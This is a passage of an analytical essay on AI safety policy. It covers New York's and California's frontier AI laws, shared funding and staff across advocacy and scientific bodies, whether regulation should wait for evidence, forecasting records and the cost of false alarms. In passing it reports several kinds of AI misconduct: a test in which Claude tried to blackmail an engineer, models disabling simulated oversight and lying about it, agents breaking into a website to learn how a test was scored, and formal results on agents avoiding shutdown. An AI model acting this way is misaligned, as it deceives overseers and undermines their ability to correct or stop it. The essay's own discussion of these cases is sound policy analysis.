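New York provides a partial check because its governor, Kathy Hochul, had no comparable expert report. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An early version resembled SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues described it and an Illinois bill as the two state bills that would require developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits.

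New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, without the audits but with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act limited its definition of harm in ways that SB 53 does not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it otherwise.

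Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Hochul's signature shows that a governor can accept a frontier AI law without commissioning her own scientists if the law is mild enough, which fits the second explanation for SB 53 better than the first.

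New York is not an independent case, however. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, had predicted that SB 53 could become a template for other states, and Hochul used it as one. Companies that already had to publish safety plans in California lost little by publishing them in New York too. Hochul may also have felt less need for a report because California had already produced one. Checking New York's legislative findings for sentences from the California report would show whether the report's influence reached New York through the text. If New York copied only the duties, it probably borrowed the law without paying much attention to the research behind it.

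In both states, large developers gave their support after legislators had removed the duties the companies liked least. It is therefore hard to say that company support got the laws passed, since the concessions may have mattered more than the endorsements that followed. Illinois's SB 315 would help separate the effect of concessions from that of endorsements if it included a mandatory audit and had the companies' support. If such an audit passed despite their opposition, that would be evidence that legislators no longer needed their approval.

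### The return of the auditors

California legislators took up audits again in other bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits. Its main backer was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow conduct rules.

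In September 2026 Newsom signed a bill that The Korea Times describes, without naming it, as the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Setting rules for auditors is a smaller step than requiring companies to hire them, but it does address one objection to the audits in SB 53. Several people who commented on the expert report's draft had warned that outside evaluators lacked agreed standards and often could not get access to the models.

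The law passed after the Hugging Face breach, in a very different climate from SB 53. Newsom signed it in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, but the legislature had finished its session on 31 August, before Coxon's warning could affect the vote. OpenAI's endorsement also came after the vote. One of its executives, Chris Lehane, said the company would support the bill at about the time the governor's office announced the signature. The endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign.

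## Whether the two routes are independent of each other

Yoshua Bengio supported the campaigners' bill in California, reviewed the governor's expert report and led the international assessment that the report relied on. A legislator who came across the same warning in the campaign, the report and the assessment might have thought that three independent sources agreed.

Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a new AI model is dangerous. A campaign group and a scientific panel each judge such questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and both call the model dangerous. If they judged independently, the chance that both would call it dangerous is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, if it is dangerous, and 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, if it is not. The official should then put the probability of danger at 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. If the group copied the panel, its opinion adds no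 information and the probability is 70 per cent.

| | Two sources agree | Five sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 84% | 99% |
| All repeat one of them | 70% | 70% |

Real cases usually fall between full copying and full independence. If the group copies the panel half the time and otherwise judges for itself, agreement between the two raises the probability to about 75 per cent.

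Whether the two routes are independent depends on how likely they are to make the same mistakes. An advocacy group and a scientific panel that both rely on the same faulty test will make the same error, even if they have never spoken. But the two routes can share people or money without copying each other, just as two scientists with the same funder can examine the evidence separately.

Overlap also makes it harder to say which route influenced a decision. If one donor funds both a campaign and the research that campaigners quote, perhaps neither would have existed without the donor. Researchers can still study what the two achieved together, but dividing the credit between them may be meaningless.

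### The same people

The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists contributors from both routes. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, were informal reviewers. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both signed campaign letters, were senior advisers. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer helped write both this report and California's, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California group's leaders, was another informal reviewer of the international report.

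The list also includes sceptics. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to have only a modest effect on productivity. A reviewer may have disagreed with much of the text, so being on the list is weak evidence that someone influenced it.

Bengio's involvement in both routes matters more, because as chair he has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. He signed the 2023 letters before governments commissioned the report, and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence while he was chairing it. The evidence may have persuaded him to sign, in which case his signatures don't make the report less reliable. But an official who has read the report should not treat Bengio's signature on a letter as a second opinion.

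### The same measurements

Both routes also rely on the same few sources of data. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. The AI 2027 team extended METR's trend to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Anthropic used the trend in a June 2026 article, *When AI builds itself*, and the international report and the UN panel both give figures of the same kind. If METR's tasks were easier for AI than ordinary programming work, all four could overestimate AI's progress.

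METR has close ties to companies and funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and that it has hired people from 80,000 Hours and from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

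None of this shows that METR's figures are wrong. The best check would be for someone with different friends and funders to repeat the work with different tasks. Climate science had a check like this around 2011, when the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the existing records of global temperature, built a new one. Some of his funding came from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. Muller found almost the same warming as the earlier records, which was much more convincing than another confirmation from the scientists he had doubted.

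Opponents of AI regulation use the same few sources as campaigners. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of frightening Washington to gain an advantage over competitors. But to show that the company is irresponsible, Wilcox cites the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. The same test came up at the June 2025 House hearing.

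### Paying for staff in government

The best-known account of shared funding, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), describes how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows worked through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. A 1970 US law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way.

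Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to make AI companies obtain licences. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was also paying for research and for a group that organised a campaign letter:

| Recipient | Work | Grants Politico reported |
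|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Research and testimony to Congress | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND, a think tank | Research on AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million in April and May 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Organised the 2023 extinction statement | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| Horizon | Fellows in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |

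A senator could therefore have read the statement, heard a Georgetown expert testify and asked a fellow for advice without realising that one foundation had helped fund all three.

Individual researchers also used both routes. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had sent to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was responding to testimony he had just heard, so his remark is better evidence of an effect than Vance's comment about AI 2027. But it shows only that the testimony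 strengthened an existing fear, and Congress has not passed a licensing law.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects their funders have an interest in. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board. Critics thought licensing would protect both companies from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy replied that its grant to OpenAI was not an investment, and that strict rules for the most capable models would mostly burden large companies.

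A licence that only the largest developers need would cost them money and spare most start-ups, but it could still stop a start-up from catching up. The evidence that Anthropic was behind the idea is weak, since its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing that June. Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That removes one conflict of interest, though the nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

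Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their views on AI or send them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also said it valued ideological diversity. Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices said the senators made their own policy decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research.

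Researchers could check these claims by comparing drafts of bills from before and after a fellow arrived. Comparing offices with and without fellows would be less reliable, because an office that wants an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI.

The longer-term effect may be greater. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for potential donors, says every fellow who finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. Haas thought experts gain lasting influence in this way, by taking permanent posts. But Congress also needs people who understand AI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that he would prefer Congress to hire its own experts, and that without such people corporate lobbyists could overpower it.

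### The charge of manufactured consensus

Critics think these connections make a small group's opinion look like the general view of experts. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Open Philanthropy could push Congress towards certain policies without legislators noticing the conflicts of interest.

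Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give a less conspiratorial account. They describe how the field's ideas develop and spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These could reinforce one another. A student worried by a forecast might seek career advice, join a group that the same donors fund, and write a paper that the next forecast cites. This could happen without anyone planning it or being insincere. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes her view that the community sustains itself by constantly renewing its own sense of urgency.

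Ahmed and colleagues chose to study this community in depth rather than its rivals. Many other fields also have conferences, prizes and a few dominant funders, so these features alone do not show that AI safety researchers are more likely to be wrong.

Transformer offers more direct evidence of a problem. Many of the field's researchers live and work close together in London and the San Francisco area and publish online without peer review. Transformer quotes a paper warning that research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who overestimated the language abilities of apes. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and many of them already expected AI to become very powerful soon. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, which makes its criticism more credible but also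 shows how widespread Coefficient's funding is.

Much of the funding is publicly disclosed, which is how journalists were able to add it up, but the disclosure is incomplete. Horizon would not tell Politico how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises pro-safety political committees for hiding some of their donors.

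Outside review is a stronger defence, at least for the international report. About 30 civil society organisations commented on the 2026 edition, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works mostly on AI's present effects on society. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, was a senior adviser. But reviewers have less influence over what a report leaves out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental impact, and the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on new risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say that they consulted widely first and that the UN panel covers the broader subjects. A critic could still see the change as a sign that the network's priorities prevailed.

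The network also disagrees in public. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build systems that improve themselves while warning about the danger. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who both campaign on existential risk, signed it. So did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. The center also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

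The statement is good evidence against central coordination, because the Center for AI Safety would be unlikely to attack a company that its own funder had backed early if funders controlled the network. It is much weaker evidence of independent thinking about the risk, because Soares, Tegmark and Anthropic's leaders all believe that AI might escape human control. They disagree about whether a company that believes this should be building AI.

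Climate science has had similar overlaps. In 2011 the IPCC publicised a finding that renewable sources could meet almost 80 per cent of the world's energy needs by 2050. The figure came from a scenario whose lead author worked for Greenpeace and was also a lead author of the relevant IPCC chapter. Critics rightly objected, but the incident did not cast doubt on warming, because many other groups had measured it with different instruments. Evidence about losing control of AI is newer and comes from far fewer sources, so a similar overlap could cast more doubt on it.

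### Companies on both routes

AI companies have more money than the foundations and also take part in both routes. In legally required disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that total covers all its lobbying, not only AI.

These disclosures leave out most other ways of influencing policy. They omit the $40 million Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the $25 million each of Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave to Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that another group backed by the firm opposed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

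On the scientific route, a Google DeepMind executive sits on the UN panel. The international report had 18 industry reviewers, but none of its writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. Companies also fund research that officials may later use. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. An official assessing whether AI is destroying jobs may find that a company that develops AI funded much of the evidence.

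A greater problem is that companies control access to their models and decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than accuracy. Another former researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's promise than for claims about its dangers. Both described only OpenAI, but if other companies do the same, published research will tend to understate the risks.

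Critics such as Wilcox accuse companies of exaggerating the dangers instead. Both accusations could be true, since an executive might warn about future systems to seem responsible while his communications staff hold back an embarrassing finding about the current product. Officials should therefore not assume that company evidence is always biased in the same direction.

Companies and their employees don't always want the same things either. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI staff had made political donations more in line with Anthropic's position than with that of their own leaders. One engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to Public First.

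### What Anthropic's new millionaires might fund

In 2026, employees of AI companies were about to become rich as their employers sold shares to the public, and many of them cared deeply about AI safety. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and was another of the international report's informal reviewers, argued in *The Flood* that their money could help politicians take the subject seriously, but that only a handful of advocacy groups were ready to spend it. He warned that if most of it went to those groups, one strategy would dominate the field, and such visible spending would provoke opponents.

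Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's testing centre. In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce many of their own AI laws. Leicht thought the safety gains were real. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelit vigil for dead children. Leicht feared the advertisements would deter other politicians from proposing compromises.

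Leicht admits that he liked the draft, but he calls the campaigners' strategy reasonable in itself. They expected to get a better deal by waiting, and they had allies, such as child safety groups and trade unions, who would never have accepted this one. He objects that nobody was funding the alternative. If ten groups with the same donors reject a bill, a legislator may mistake a single objection for ten independent ones.

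Later events give his argument mixed support. Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, part of the network he considered too dominant. But Trahan did not abandon the subject, and one of the three bills proposing a regulator with power to block dangerous models grew out of her earlier work with a Republican. On safety, at least, waiting seems to have led to a better offer, although the attack on Hugging Face probably contributed more to that than the advertisements did.

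The backlash began before most Anthropic employees could sell their shares. Schultz and Christenson (2026), in *Republicans fret Anthropic IPO will enrich ‘evil’ far-left donors*, quote an unnamed source who compared the staff to "200 George Soroses", a reference to the billionaire who funds progressive causes. Freedom Bunker's *Republicans Fear Anthropic’s IPO Will Create ‘200 George Soroses’* (2026) adds that one Republican strategist was not worried. On the left, Common Dreams' *Public Warning* reports that campaigners called for a wealth tax to stop AI fortunes from shaping the rules. Leicht had expected a reaction against narrow spending on AI safety, but these critics mostly objected to the donors' wealth or their support for Democrats.

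It is too early to know whether the money will narrow the field. Canelakes reports an estimate that Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity, and that the company's matching contributions could add roughly $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but Anthropic describes these promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

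American charities cannot support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so any of this money that goes to AI safety may help research more than campaigns. It could pay for the independent checks the field lacks, or make the field more dependent on a single company. For instance, an organisation that tests Anthropic's models might come to rely on donated Anthropic shares, and its budget would then rise and fall with the value of the company it was supposed to check.

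## Whether policy should wait for scientific evidence

An official who learns that her sources share funders, staff and data might prefer to wait until independent researchers have checked their claims. The general argument for giving the scientific route priority is:

1. Policy should rest on sound evidence.
2. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is not yet sound.
3. Costly rules to prevent such a catastrophe should therefore wait.

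Gavin Newsom relied partly on the argument that policy should wait for scientific evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes others who have made versions of it. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in a 2024 article, asking for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy".

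The conclusion follows from the two premises only if waiting does less harm than acting on weak evidence, an assumption people reject when they buy fire insurance.

### Who controls the evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the evidence available to officials is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no record of unprecedented ones until they happen. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

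Companies also produce much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to American regulators, warns of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions.

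Casper and colleagues cite tobacco as their main precedent. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", so that it would not have to retract that action later. The US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking caused lung cancer. Casper and colleagues print the doctor's words beside similar statements about climate change and AI, with the topics removed, and ask readers to guess which is which.

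The game is effective, but it shows only that people with a bad case have used this argument. The statement about tobacco looks foolish because smoking turned out to be deadly. By contrast, when American regulators proposed banning saccharin in 1977 because it caused cancer in rats, Congress delayed the ban to allow more research, as the industry wanted. Scientists later found that the way saccharin harmed rats did not apply to people.

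Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's authors, including a vice-president of Meta and the co-founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not show that the article's argument is wrong. Bommasani published a later version in *Science* in 2025, with all three leaders of California's expert group among his co-authors.

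### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules at once, because those rules generate the missing evidence.

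They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 at least in part, and Britain had adopted one, a government institute.

Without these rules, officials who wait for companies to volunteer evidence of a danger may never get it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

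The two sides are closer on this than they first seem. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in their report for California that "carefully tailored policy" speeds up scientific understanding. The law that followed, SB 53, consists mostly of process rules.

The usual argument for waiting is that weak evidence leads to bad law, and this applies to process rules too. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. It also reports that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. If a law required one of those tests, officials might keep receiving reassuring scores long after the test had stopped being informative. Casper and colleagues reply to complaints about cost that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on their list, but this doesn't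 address the cost to smaller companies that have made no such promise.

Some opponents fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded officials. Their answer is reasonable as long as the information is balanced. But incident reports describe failures, and a regulator who reads nothing else could overestimate the danger.

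*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what is uncertain and revise their rules as they learn more. This keeps rules from becoming entrenched only if legislators revisit them. They could force themselves to do so by making a rule expire unless they renew it.

### How sound the case for catastrophe is

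The second premise is hardest to dispute for loss of control. Thorstad argues that governments' unprecedented concern about existential risk from AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and gives Rishi Sunak's summit and SB 1047 as examples of that concern. He does not think the argument that AI systems will seek power is strong enough, because it runs together three claims:

- Power would help AI systems achieve many different goals.
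- Many AI systems would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control.

The first claim is plausible, but the argument depends on the third, which Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize mathematically in 2021. They used a simple model of an agent that values some outcomes more than others, and considered every way of reassigning those values among the outcomes. In most cases the agent avoids being switched off, because staying on leaves more outcomes available to it.

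Thorstad replies that we can't learn much about which values an agent will have by counting the values it could have. A man who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, so most random changes to his values would make him a criminal. But it isn't luck that he obeys the law, because his upbringing gave him the values he has.

Another of Thorstad's replies now looks weaker. He argued that language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes of earlier systems, and reported that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that current training can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions". So an agent may understand a rule and break it anyway. But Thorstad's main objection stands, because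 breaking into a website to learn how a test is scored is very different from seeking permanent control over humanity.

His objection also does not address misuse. SB 1047 was partly about people using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, which they could do even if the AI had no desires of its own.

Surveys show that AI experts are divided over catastrophic risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The experts tended to fall into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can switch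 off and those who saw it as an agent that might resist.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with many goals. He suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and Thorstad knows the concept thoroughly and still rejects the argument. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship he belonged to.

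Bengio and colleagues treat the evidence as uneven:

| Risk | What the 2026 report considers supported | What it considers uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
| Biological weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop attackers |
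| Loss of control | In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and lied about it | Whether such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control |

They used evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. But in a February 2026 interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By September the UN panel had found all three conditions for loss of control in a real incident.

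The two bodies disagree less than this suggests, because they define "loss of control" differently. The UN panel uses it to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The July attack comes close to the panel's definition but does not meet the narrower one, because people stopped the agents. The second premise therefore still holds for human extinction. It was already doubtful for cyberattacks when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and events have weakened it for loss of control.

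### What a year of waiting is worth

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, so policymakers must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long.

Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the threat is real. The expected loss is 20, so the rule is worth having if the choice is now or never. But suppose a year of research would settle whether the threat is real. An official who acts now pays 10 for certain. If she waits and the threat is not real, she pays nothing. If it is real, she pays 10 for the rule at the end of the year, unless the threat strikes first and she loses 1,000. Let q be the chance that a real threat strikes within the year:

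Expected cost of waiting = 0.02 × (1,000q + 10(1 − q)) = 0.2 + 19.8q

This is less than 10 as long as q is below about 0.49, so waiting is better unless a real threat has at least a roughly even chance of striking within the year. Two people who agree about everything else should therefore make different choices if one puts that chance at 10 per cent and the other at 60 per cent.

The threshold moves a great deal when the other figures change:

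| Change to the example | Wait if the chance of a real threat striking within the year is below |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| The threat is 1% likely to be real | 100%, so waiting is never worse |
| The threat is 5% likely to be real | 19% |
| The threat is 10% likely to be real | 9% |
| The rule costs 1 | 5% |
| The loss would be 10,000 | 5% |
| Research has a 50% chance of settling the matter | 25% |
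| Research has a 10% chance of settling the matter | 5% |
| The rule works only half the time | 100%, so waiting is never worse |

In the rows on research, an official who still has no answer after a year adopts the rule then. With the original costs and probability, she should wait only if research is at least twice as likely to settle the question in that year as the threat, if real, is to cause harm. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for questions that an experiment can answer soon, such as whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen. It is much weaker for loss of control, because models can increasingly detect tests, and the UN panel doubts that today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them.

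In the last row, which represents the worry about bad law, the rule works half the time and prevents an expected loss of only 10, the same as its cost. The row for a rule that costs 1 supports Casper and colleagues, since most of their process rules cost little and would also make research more likely to succeed. An official can adopt those now and still wait before deciding on a costly ban.

People who disagree about the probability of an existential catastrophe will not agree on a policy. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, a calculation based on these estimates can justify neither an expensive rule nor waiting.

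The size of the loss causes a similar problem. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 100, ten times the cost of the rule. Almost any precaution would pass that test, which is a reason to distrust the calculation when the loss is enormous and the probability is a guess.

### Whose forecasts have been right

Officials have to rely on forecasts to judge how fast a threat might arrive. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute compared the probabilities they had given to four AI results that later occurred:

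| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four mistakes are closer to one, because anyone who underestimated language models would have made them all. But other contests had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests between 2021 and 2023 in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The researchers improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

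Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress. Those in the 2022 tournament expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend.

People who warn about AI, by contrast, have tended to predict faster progress than occurred. Measurable trends moved at about two-thirds of the pace forecast in AI 2027, by its authors' own grading. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was not yet campaigning about AI risk, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Nobody appears to have scored advocates' forecasts as a group, so these examples may not be typical.

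In the waiting calculation, the loss can be 1,000 if officials wait too long because a forecaster expected too little progress, and 10 if they act too soon because a forecaster expected too much. This is a reason to worry more about the panels' errors than about those of AI 2027, but only if the threat is real. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks doesn't seem to show who is right about that, since the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on existential risk.

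### What a false alarm costs

If officials face 50 separate threats like the one in the example, on average one will be real. Adopting the rule every time costs 500 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so it is good policy. But it also produces 49 false alarms, and the public may stop listening to warnings long before the fiftieth.

The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from weather warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 had threatened the state and struck elsewhere, they found little sign that the false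 alarms had made people less willing to evacuate.

Warnings about AI are closer to *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, than to weather warnings, which are frequent and soon proved right or wrong. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They did not, and opponents of environmental regulation have quoted him ever since. But governments still agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, on the advice of other scientists with better measurements. Ehrlich's mistake seems to have hurt his own reputation more than the credibility of later environmental warnings.

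The calculation can include the harm from lost credibility. If each unnecessary rule causes an expected loss of 5 by making later warnings less effective, the threshold for waiting rises from 49 to 74 per cent. The 5 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for AI.

It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. Companies and governments spent heavily to fix computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the work prevented a disaster or was mostly unnecessary. If an AI safety law succeeded in preventing a disaster, people would similarly doubt whether the law had been needed.

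Reassurance can also damage credibility. In 1989 a British scientific working party judged it "most unlikely" that BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, would affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance for years, and one fed his young daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef.
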